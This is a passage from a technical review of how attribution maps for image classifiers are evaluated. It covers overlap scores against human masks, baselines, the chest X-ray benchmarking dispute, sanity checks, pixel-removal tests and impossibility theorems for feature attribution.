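Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that IoU favours maps that fill the object, when a classifier may well rely on parts of it. They propose two scores that use the graded values. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all influence that falls inside the mask:

mass accuracy = Σ_{i in G} R_i / Σ_i R_i = 26/40 = 0.65

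Here R_i is the value of pixel i. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-valued pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. In the example, K is 6 and the six highest values are 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 3. Four of these pixels are on the object, so the score is 4/6.

Mass accuracy removes the preference for full coverage, because a map with all its influence on one pixel of the object scores 1. Rank accuracy removes less of it, since it reaches 1 only if the K highest pixels fill the mask exactly. If r is the rank accuracy, then IoU with K pixels kept is r / (2 − r), so rank accuracy and IoU always put maps of the same image in the same order. In practice, mass and rank accuracy also often agree. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations of 0.87 and 0.89 between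 them in two sets of chest X-ray classifiers.

Both scores need a single, non-negative value per pixel, but many attribution methods produce three signed values, one for each colour. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining these values and reported the best result for each method and score. This favours the methods, and a comparison of classifiers would have to fix one rule in advance.

When the human map is graded too, as the ClickMe maps are, researchers can correlate the two maps. Fel and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which replaces each map's values with their ranks and correlates the ranks:

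ρ = cov(rank R, rank H) / (σ_rank R × σ_rank H)

H is the human map and σ is a standard deviation. Fel and colleagues average ρ over images and divide by their noise ceiling of 0.66. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses this protocol.

ρ between the example map and its mask is 0.75, with tied pixels sharing their average rank. Ranks protect the score from extreme values. If the 9 in the corner were 900, ρ would stay the same, while mass accuracy would fall from 0.65 to 0.03. But every pixel's rank counts, even when the pixel has almost no influence. If the 17 zeros in the example were replaced by tiny, distinct values, ρ would drop to 0.62 with no visible change in the map. Fel and colleagues used plain gradients, which are speckled with this kind of noise, so it may account for part of the distance they measured between networks and people.

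Studies that compare maps with gaze borrow their scores from eye-tracking research. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) applies five of them to vision transformers:

- Pearson's correlation, which uses the values themselves in place of ranks.
- Similarity, which scales each map to sum to 1 and adds up the smaller of the two values at every pixel.
- Kullback-Leibler divergence, from the model's map to the human one.
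- Normalised scanpath saliency, the map's average value at the points where people looked, in standard deviations above the map's mean.
- The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a point people looked at has a higher value than another point.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) scores the match using Pearson's correlation and two other measures, one based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence and one on the chi-square distance. The chi-square measure heavily penalizes differences where both maps are weak, so it is better suited to comparing minor details than to checking whether the main regions match.

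*Attention IoU* (2025) adapts IoU to graded maps. It scales each map to sum to 1, then divides a weighted intersection by a union. As with ordinary IoU, the score runs from 0 for maps with nothing in common to 1 for identical maps, but there is no threshold to choose. The method can also compare two attribution maps, such as those for "smiling" and "blond hair" from one network.

### What a random or central map would score

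These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, so the right-hand column below gives the average score when the example map's 25 values are shuffled at random.

| Score | Example map | Shuffled map |
|---|---|---|
| IoU, five pixels kept | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Ground-truth coverage | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Saliency coverage | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Pointing game | 0 | 0.24 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.67 | 0.24 |
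| Similarity | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.75 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.50 |

A random guess in the pointing game succeeds 6 times in 25, because the object covers 6 of the 25 pixels. An IoU of 0.38 is better than it sounds, since five randomly chosen pixels would score at least that high only about 7% of the time. A map can have an AUC as high as 0.92 even though its strongest pixel is off the object.

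The size of the object affects these comparisons. If it filled 20 of the 25 pixels, a random guess would win the pointing game 80% of the time, while a map that marks five pixels could not get an IoU above 0.25. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* notes that when the marked region covers nearly the whole input, high mass accuracy is trivial, and so is high IoU if one keeps as many points as the region contains. Object size also affects the scores of real networks. The three smile detectors from the first section had near-perfect pointing game scores against the facial skin mask, but an IoU of only 0.13 to 0.24.

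Position matters as well when most objects are near the centre. In the example, a map that always marked the central 3 × 3 block, whatever the image, would have an IoU of 0.67 and win the pointing game. Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured this on real photographs by always pointing at the centre:

| Hits in the pointing game | All PASCAL VOC photographs | Difficult PASCAL VOC photographs |
|---|---|---|
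| Centre of the image | 69.5% | 42.6% |
| Relevance propagation | 68.1% | 41.3% |
| Plain gradient | 78.6% | 59.8% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 78.7% | 61.7% |

The three attribution methods here explain the same network, CNN-S. Relevance propagation's score of 68.1% is unimpressive compared with the centre baseline in the first row. The gap between the methods and the centre is much larger on the difficult photographs, in which the target objects cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. The centre scored only 27.7% on COCO, where scenes are more crowded and objects are marked with outlines instead of boxes.

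For graded human maps, the equivalent baseline is an average map, like the average ClickMe map that half of Fel and colleagues' 84 networks failed to beat. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes the shared pattern from the correlation. It averages the human maps of all the other images and calculates how well a model's map matches people's fixations after accounting for this average. The correction also lowers the human upper bound, from 0.272 to 0.237 on one task and from 0.248 to 0.203 on another, so some of the agreement among people was only a common tendency to look at the centre. The same paper also uses shuffled AUC, which compares the points where people looked in an image with points where they looked in other images, which are just as central.

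*Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) finds that studies typically use one type of mask, one kind of score and one threshold, without testing whether another combination would change the result.

### Eight patterns of coverage and correctness

The overlap scores don't depend on whether the classifier was right. Shared Interest, by Boggust and colleagues, combines the scores with the classifier's correctness to sort decisions into eight cases, four for right answers and four for wrong ones.

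| Overlap with the mask | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned: a trailer truck, with nearly all of its box influential | Confuser: a moped classed as "motor scooter" |
| High saliency coverage, low ground-truth coverage | Sufficient subset: a tractor, from its tyre | Insufficient subset: a shopping cart classed as "whippet", from the faces of two dogs in it |
| High ground-truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context dependent: a streetcar, with its tracks | Context confusion: a trailer truck classed as "harvester", with the field beside it |
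| Low IoU | Sufficient context: a snowmobile, from a helmet | Distractor: a moped classed as "church", from a church behind it |

Sorting images this way takes much less time than looking through thousands of maps, and it separates different kinds of decisions that can have the same IoU. The tractor and the streetcar could both have an IoU of 0.2, but the classifier relied on too little of the tractor and too much of the area around the streetcar.

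Boggust and colleagues choose which values count as "high" and "low" from the distribution of scores for each attribution method and threshold. The same decision can therefore change category when the method or threshold changes. Some decisions, such as the 5 × 5 example with coverages of 0.5 and 0.6, fit no category.

The sufficient subset is the hardest case to interpret. It may mean that the annotation is too generous, since people can also recognise a dog from its face alone, or that the classifier relies on too little and will fail when the tyre is out of view. The dermatologist who reviewed the skin cancer classifier agreed with its answers in such cases, but was concerned when the unused part of a lesion contained signs of cancer. Overlap doesn't prove that the subset is sufficient, which would require hiding the rest of the tractor and checking that the answer stays the same. In the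 tractor photograph, Boggust and colleagues kept LIME's five most influential patches, which may be too few to cover an object that fills the picture.

### A comparison of 195 classifiers

Bang and colleagues compare whole classifiers by their average score over all images, which they call explanation alignment. They calculated it for 195 networks trained on ImageNet, with 1 to 200 million parameters and accuracies that spanned more than 25 percentage points. They used ImageNet's bounding boxes as the human importance maps. They computed plain gradient maps for all 195 networks, and also Grad-CAM maps, thresholded at 0.5, for the 150 with convolutional layers.

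Average IoU depended heavily on the attribution method, ranging from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Much of this gap probably comes from the shape of the maps. Grad-CAM produces smooth regions, which can fill a box, while gradients produce scattered dots. A map that marks every second pixel of an object cannot have an IoU above 0.5. Comparing one classifier's gradient score with another's Grad-CAM score would therefore be a mistake.

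Some comparisons between models are unreliable even when the attribution method is the same. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks on plain gradients, but their gradient maps tend to show rectangular blocks that follow the image patches. Bang and colleagues conclude that the scores are not directly comparable between the two designs. They recommend an attribution method made for transformers, but using a different method for each design would bring back the problem of comparing scores across methods.

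IoU and the pointing game ranked the classifiers in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.902. Bang and colleagues consider the two interchangeable for comparing models. This is compatible with the reversal in the Excitation Backprop tests, which varied the attribution method and kept the network fixed. Part of the correlation may come from large differences between families of networks, which would move both scores together. The two scores can still rank similar candidates differently. For one of the smile detectors, the pointing game put the mouth ahead of the nose (39% to 30%), while IoU put the nose slightly ahead (0.17 to 0.15).

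Accuracy and alignment often diverged, as these four networks show:

| Network | Attribution method | Accuracy | IoU | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-1.6GF | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| ResNeSt-269e | Plain gradient | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| MobileNetV3, small version | Plain gradient | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The first two are almost equally accurate, but their IoU differs by 0.22. Among the gradient results, the less accurate network has the higher score. Bang and colleagues suspect that the boxes are the cause, because MobileNetV3's maps are unfocused and ImageNet's boxes tend to be large. The comparison doesn't include a centre baseline, which would have helped to test this.

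A low score can also occur because the map is unfaithful, meaning it doesn't accurately show which pixels influenced the classifier. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) nevertheless lists IoU, the two coverages and the pointing game as measures of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that such scores mix faithfulness with plausibility.

Bang and colleagues expected classifiers with high explanation alignment scores to adapt better to new images. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, by training a simple classifier on each network's internal features with one example per class. Accuracy did not correlate with the score, so the score may not predict how well a classifier generalises. But CIFAR-100 images usually contain a single object, so a network that relies on backgrounds may lose little accuracy there, which makes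 this a weak test of the expected benefit.

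## Do the maps show what the classifier used?

An attribution map can miss the region people marked for three reasons. The classifier may have relied on pixels that people don't use, the map may be unfaithful, or the marked region may leave out evidence that people do use. Suppose a classifier detects an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray. People have outlined the heart, but the map highlights the edge of the ribcage. The classifier may have learned something irrelevant about that area, or the attribution method may have wrongly assigned influence to it. The ribs may also be good evidence that the outline leaves out, since radiologists judge heart size by comparing the heart's width with the chest's.

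The overlap score can be equally low in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to alter the highlighted pixels and see how the classifier and people respond.

| Explanation of the mismatch | Classifier's score after the change | People's judgement after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier relied on pixels people don't use | Different | The same |
| The map is unfaithful | The same | Either |
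| The marked region is incomplete | Different | Different |

Like occlusion, this test can miss evidence that appears twice in an image. More than one explanation can also apply to the same image.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared maps from seven attribution methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others drew a second set, and its agreement with the reference served as the human benchmark. The classifiers were groups of 30 convolutional networks trained only on diagnostic labels. Saporta and colleagues scored the maps by IoU and by hit rate, also called the pointing game. They counted only X-rays on which the classifier had correctly detected the finding, so wrong diagnoses did not lower the scores.

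Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 did best overall, but in the preprint its IoU was on average 26.6% worse than the human benchmark and its hit rate 29.4% worse. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. IoU was 76.2% worse than the benchmark for lung lesions, but 56.1% better for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Grad-CAM could exceed the benchmark for consolidation only if the two groups of radiologists differed considerably in where they drew its edge, so some of the variation between findings comes from the human outlines.

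A classifier can also be accurate and still score badly on location. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the classifier's AUC was 0.969, but the IoU was 0.163 and the hit rate 0.357. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to an X-ray with the finding than to one without it. Grad-CAM's coarse cells can't trace a thin tube, which may explain the low IoU and some of the misses. But the scores don't rule out that the classifier recognised these patients by something that tends to accompany a device.

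Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the classifier or the attribution method was at fault, but they conclude that the methods need improvement before doctors can rely on them. Baniecki and colleagues reply that such comparisons mainly test the classifier. They trained a DenseNet-121 on the same collection of X-rays, then fine-tuned it on 668 images with outlines, using an additional penalty:

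loss = classification loss + α × ‖map − mask‖²

One version learned to produce Grad-CAM maps that matched the outlines. Another was trained with inverted masks, so that its maps would fall outside the outlines.

| | Partly collapsed lung: AUC | Partly collapsed lung: hit rate | Widened area between the lungs: AUC | Widened area between the lungs: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
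| Trained towards the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained away from the outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Every row used the same attribution method and network design, and the two fine-tuned versions had nearly the same accuracy, so a low hit rate is not a fixed property of Grad-CAM. But the experiment doesn't prove that the networks relied on different parts of the lung. The penalty acts on the map, and a network may learn to produce a different map while using much the same evidence. Baniecki and colleagues note that training can change the maps without any loss of performance, and cite earlier work in which Heo and colleagues did this deliberately. Hiding the outlined area and comparing how much each version's score dropped would have helped show whether the two versions used different evidence.

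The effect was also much smaller in their main experiment, which covered three network designs and four attribution methods, but not Grad-CAM. Averaged over the images, the share of influence inside the outline differed by at most 0.17 between the two versions. It hardly differed with relevance propagation, though the fine-tuning worked poorly with that method. The safest reading of both studies is that a localisation score reflects both the classifier and the attribution method. Separating the two requires tests that don't depend on human outlines.

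### Randomising the network

A map that shows what a network learned should change if that learning is removed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this in two ways. The first test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down to the input, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The second trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise its training set. In the experiments, this network reached more than 95% accuracy on the training set but did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

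Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed the first one completely, because its maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by the Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a classifier. This is a serious problem for the highest match with human maps that Langlois and colleagues found, which came from a smoothed version of guided backpropagation.

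After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several layers of the network, a person could still make out the bird in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. But the signs of the values had changed, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation stayed much higher when they ignored the signs. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, which copies the picture into the map. Comparing the maps' absolute values with a human mask could therefore give a high score for the outline of the bird in the photograph, whatever the network had learned.

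Later work questioned how much the tests prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, was sensitive to random weights, and notes that results depend on how the random weights are drawn. A map that changes with the weights may still be wrong about both the trained and the randomized network. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls the test necessary but not sufficient and recommends several random runs.

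Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, go further and argue that the tests can't rank methods. Their first objection concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of the measures used to compare maps. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

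C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the means are equal, both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.50, and a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. Since low similarity counts as success, a method that ignored the network and produced new random dots each time would get a nearly perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy, so some of their success may come from the noise.

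Binder and colleagues also object that randomising only the top layers should leave part of a faithful map unchanged. They write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the untouched lower layers and g for the randomised upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to the flat surface of a lake, no choice of g can make the output depend on the lake, and a faithful map should give it no influence before or after. Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated with the old ones, so the maps had good reason to stay similar.

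These arguments undermine rankings based on partial randomisation, but they don't justify guided backpropagation. By the end of Adebayo and colleagues' procedure, every weight in the network is random, so nothing it learned is left for a faithful map to preserve. The guided backpropagation maps still did not change.

However, when Binder and colleagues covered parts of photographs with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation predicted the effect on the score substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The two findings are compatible if object edges usually matter to the classifier in ordinary photographs. A map that traces edges would then often rank the right pixels highly for any reasonable network. It would be least reliable for a classifier that relies on something unexpected, which is what a study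 of feature alignment most needs to detect.

### Removing pixels in order of importance

The score in the deletion test is the area under a curve that gives the class probability p(t) once the most influential share t of the pixels has gone:

deletion score = ∫₀¹ p(t) dt

Suppose the probability is 1 for the full image and drops to 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels is removed. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25. If another map's order gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the area is 0.6, so the first map's order removes the important pixels sooner. For insertion, a larger area is better.

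*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applies both tests to 200 photographs of hand signs, with a blurred image as the baseline:

| | Grad-CAM order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.211 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.888 | 0.605 |

The paper concludes that the network relies on the highlighted region. The difference between Grad-CAM order and random order is clear, but random order is a weak comparison. Grad-CAM order removes a compact region, while random order removes scattered pixels and leaves traces of the whole hand visible for longer. A plain disc over the middle of each picture might also beat random order, even though it contains no information about the network. Equally smooth regions, such as the Grad-CAM maps of other photographs, would be a more informative control.

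Results from different papers are hard to compare because the details of the test vary. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the score is for the predicted class or the correct one. Papers can also differ on whether a higher score is better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least influential pixels first and stops at 90%, so a higher deletion score is better there.

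The larger difficulty is missingness bias, since the score may fall only because the altered photograph is unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this by retraining:

1. Calculate a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in all of them with a uniform colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
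4. Compare this with the accuracy after removing the same share at random.

If a map identifies the informative pixels, a network trained on images with those pixels removed should do worse than one trained on images with random pixels removed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several attribution methods were close to random on this test.

A faithful map can still fail remove-and-retrain, because the new network can use evidence that the original did not. Suppose two features, a and b, predict the class equally well and a classifier uses only a. A faithful map highlights a. Once a is removed, the new network learns b and its accuracy hardly falls, so the map fails the test. The test measures whether the highlighted pixels hold information about the class that is unavailable elsewhere in the image, which may not be what the original classifier used.

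The new network can also learn to recognise a class from the shape of the holes. If a map covers birds very exactly, for example, the removed area is shaped like a bird. A later test called ROAD makes the holes harder to recognise by replacing each missing pixel with a value estimated from its neighbours, plus some noise. It works on the original network without retraining. ROAD reduces the problem of unfamiliar images, although smoothly filled images still don't look like ordinary photographs when most of the pixels are missing.

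### Images in which the relevant pixels are known

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building images in which they control the evidence. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) reassigned the labels of existing images so that the original content was less useful, then added a feature that indicated the new label. If there are two classes and the new labels are random, a network that ignores the added feature will be right about half the time. High accuracy on new images therefore proves that the network uses the feature, and a faithful map should assign it most of the importance. Zhou and colleagues found several deficiencies in the methods they tested, and recommend testing a method this way before applying it to data where no one knows which features the network uses.

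The accuracy check is essential, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* also recommends it, because a planted clue is only useful for testing a map if the network has learned it. The network had learned the coloured squares on handwritten digits, since accuracy fell when the colours changed. Baniecki and colleagues warn that networks don't always use the features that the designers of synthetic data intended.

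Image grids can test a map without retraining the network. A researcher puts four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid, calculates a map for one class and measures how much of the positive influence lies in the quarter showing that class. An uninformative map would score about 25%. However, the network can also use the other three photographs, so influence assigned to them isn't necessarily an error. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, therefore also tested networks altered so that the other photographs had no connection to the class score. Any influence a map assigns to them is then certainly an error. The choice of layer also affects the scores, and Grad-CAM normally works at the last convolutional layer while gradients work at the input, so they compared methods at the same layer.

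*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated cartoon birds whose species differ in parts such as the beak, wings and tail. A program can redraw a bird without its beak, leaving a natural-looking background. The change in the class score measures how important the beak is to that classifier, and the map should assign the beak a matching influence. The test therefore doesn't require assuming which part the classifier learned. However, because it defines importance as the effect of removal, it can miss a part that gives the classifier the same information as another part. Good results on cartoon birds also may not carry over to X-rays.

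### Can a map reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Maps would be most valuable if they exposed shortcuts that nobody had thought to test for. Bang and colleagues argue that comparing maps with human masks does this, because the person drawing the mask only has to mark what is relevant, such as the digit in their digit experiment. Influential pixels outside the mask are a sign that the classifier may be using a shortcut.

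Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) were much less hopeful in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers that verifiably relied on planted signals, then tested whether attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation would reveal this to someone who did not know the signal. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Maps also sometimes suggested that a classifier relied on a signal when it did not.

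The two studies tested different situations. The coloured square was small, distinct and well away from the digit, so any influence the map assigned to it fell outside the mask. A blur has no separate location, so if a classifier uses the sharpness of the background, its map may highlight the edge of the animal, where sharp and blurred areas meet, and overlap well with the annotation. The claim that no hypothesis is needed also depends on the mask, which is itself a hypothesis about where all the legitimate evidence lies. That hypothesis is reasonable for white digits on a black background but less so for the enlarged heart.

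Even in the digit experiment, the network that had to use the digit failed the mask test in about 30% of images. These false alarms could have led someone who saw only that network's maps to look for a shortcut that did not exist. Bang and colleagues had a second network for comparison, but a developer with one classifier usually does not. Overlap scores are therefore useful for choosing which images to investigate, but someone still has to identify the suspicious feature and change it to confirm that the classifier depends on it.

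### Do maps help people predict a classifier?

A faithful map may still be of little use to the person looking at it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested how useful attribution maps are by having participants study a classifier's answers, with or without the maps, and then predict its answers on new images. If the maps conveyed how the classifier worked, the participants who saw them should have made better predictions.

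The benefit of the maps depended heavily on the task. They helped people discover that a classifier for huskies and wolves relied on the background, and they helped with a classifier that told leaves apart by details unfamiliar to most people. They did not help people understand a classifier's errors on ImageNet photographs. Scores on automatic tests of faithfulness were also a poor guide to which maps were useful. The husky result is more encouraging than the findings of Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, probably because a snowy background is easy to see and name once a map highlights it.

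Asking people whether they like a map doesn't measure whether it shows what the classifier used. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues collected about 633,000 ratings of 20 explanation methods from 24 trained participants. The questions included whether an explanation matched the participant's own and whether it was easy to understand. Participants tended to prefer maps to lists of concepts, and they rated methods such as LIME and SHAP well. They rated maps of ResNet-50 higher than maps of two transformer-based models, possibly because researchers developed many of the methods on ResNet-50.

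These ratings measure plausibility, and Kazmierczak and colleagues propose to use them alongside measures of faithfulness, which is sensible for designing explanations that people can follow. In one of their applications, a program trained on the ratings predicts how people would judge each map and selects the method with the best predicted rating for each image. This is riskier for research on feature alignment, because if a classifier relied on the snow, the program would tend to pick whichever map happened to highlight the dog.

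### Which methods do best now?

The broadest recent comparison, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), tests 13 attribution methods on eight networks, from convolutional networks to several types of transformer. With boxes as the human regions, Grad-CAM and related methods had the highest localisation scores on convolutional networks and most transformers. They did poorly on transformers with linear attention, which needs less computation because it avoids comparing every patch with every other. Their maps were also not very robust on transformers that do compare all patches. Attention rollout produced consistently stable maps but localised poorly.

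Neither result shows which method is faithful. Scoring against boxes favours Grad-CAM's smooth regions, and a map can be stable because it responds to little. A method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable. The paper's most direct measure of faithfulness is the correlation between the influence values of groups of pixels and the change in score when those pixels are altered. The methods differed little on this measure, so it gives no strong reason to prefer the ones that did best on localisation.

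On two standard vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports that its method can match or outperform methods that search for the best map separately for each image. The paper compares them using deletion, insertion and two related tests that track accuracy as the most or least influential regions are removed. It attributes the advantage to its maps' finer detail, since many competing methods work only with whole patches. These results come from the method's developers, cover only one family of networks, and are subject to the general problems of removing pixels.

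No method does best on every test, so the choice should depend on the purpose. A method for measuring feature alignment should at least produce maps that change with the network's weights and the chosen class. This rules out guided backpropagation and makes plain rollout a poor choice. Grad-CAM meets both conditions on convolutional networks but can't resolve small features. A high alignment score from Grad-CAM also needs to be confirmed by altering the image.

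Another option is to build a classifier whose maps need no separate attribution method. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies the patches of a chest X-ray separately and combines the results, so each patch's contribution to the answer is part of the calculation. It uses the outlines that Saporta and colleagues published to compare these contributions with maps from Grad-CAM and two related methods on an ordinary network. If the map from such a model misses an outline, the cause must be the classifier or the outline, because there is no separate attribution method. However, the model can't combine evidence from distant patches before judging them, as a radiologist does when comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest.

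## What can an attribution map not prove?

Even a correctly calculated attribution map may not support the conclusion someone draws from it. The map reduces a complicated function to one number per pixel, so very different classifiers can have the same map. Several mathematical results show which conclusions this loss of information rules out, but each result depends on assumptions about the attribution method, the classifier or the images.

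### Different functions with the same attribution

Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness, so their attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. If a classifier has only one input, completeness alone determines the attribution. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare three functions of the input t:

| Function | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
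|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ equals t everywhere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f₂ rises as 4t to 2 at t = ½, then falls in a straight line through 1 at t = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| f₃ falls from 1 to ½ at t = ½, then equals t | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

f₁ and f₂ have the same attribution, but a slight increase in the input raises one score and lowers the other. f₁ and f₃ are identical above t = ½, yet their attributions differ. A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that increasing a pixel would raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't show that the score is insensitive to the pixel.

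*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, a linear method gives each pixel an attribution that depends only on that pixel's function. The theorems also assume that the baseline lies outside the range of values the researcher is asking about, and that the classifier could be any function from a rich class. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

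With a single baseline image, the proof is short. Choose any behaviour g for the score when pixel j is near its actual value x_j, and choose any number φ. Then construct a score that depends only on pixel j, follows g near x_j, and equals g(x_j) − φ at the baseline. Linearity reduces the problem to one pixel, and completeness gives

attribution of pixel j = g(x_j) − [g(x_j) − φ] = φ

Every attribution is therefore compatible with every local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence in terms of a test. Someone looks at the attribution and decides whether the classifier has a certain property, such as responding to changes in a watermark. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the property when it is present, and specificity is the probability of ruling it out when it is absent. If both have to hold for every classifier in the class, then

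specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin does equally well, with 0.5 for each.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may behave more regularly than the worst case. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that a linear summary can't be expected to capture a very complicated function. But f₂ consists of only two straight lines, so complexity is not really the cause. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the attribution can often have the wrong sign in a family of simple curves. For example, let the score be at² − t, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let the baseline average over t = −0.8 and t = 0.8. At t = 1, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

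A better defence of Integrated Gradients is that it measures how much the score changes between the baseline and the input. Both f₁ and f₂ rose by 1, and the attribution correctly reflects that. Studies of feature alignment usually make a similar comparison, between an image and one in which the evidence is absent. The theorems matter more to a developer who wants to know how the classifier would respond if part of the image changed slightly.

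Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on three collections of small images, including MNIST. They asked whether increasing a single pixel would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Answers based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Completeness can't be the only cause, because answers based on plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which are not complete, were also close to random. Single pixels have little meaning in a photograph, and the experiment doesn't show that the methods would do as badly on whole regions.

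### Testing a specific question directly

The theorems don't prevent researchers from learning about a classifier by running it on more images. Suppose the question is whether changing one pixel by up to δ can change the score by at least ε, and the score never changes faster than L per unit of input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that trying n random values detects such a pixel with probability

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

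and never raises a false alarm when the pixel has no effect. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five values are enough for a sensitivity of 0.92. The cost rises exponentially with the number of pixels. For a watermark of 10 pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 0.9 takes roughly 20,000 evaluations.

That many evaluations are needed for a guarantee that holds for every function whose slope stays within the limit. Covering the watermark takes one evaluation but shows only the effect of that change. A gradient also takes little computation, and it reliably shows whether the score responds to a small enough change. But how small the change must be depends on the function, and the gradient doesn't show this.

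Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this limitation precise in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the classifier could plausibly be. Under this definition, a gradient is uninformative if all one knows about the classifier is that it is differentiable, because the slope at one point barely constrains the function a short distance away. SHAP is also uninformative about decision trees. Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative.

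*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a proof about counterfactual explanations, which are altered inputs that would receive a different answer. For example, an altered photograph of a husky might show what it would take for a classifier to answer "wolf". The proof shows that if the classifier's score could be any continuous function, knowing this one photograph puts almost no limit on its answers to other photographs. The proof doesn't apply if the explanation also guarantees some stability in the answers. Running the classifier on a few similar photographs can provide evidence of stability, but can't guarantee it.

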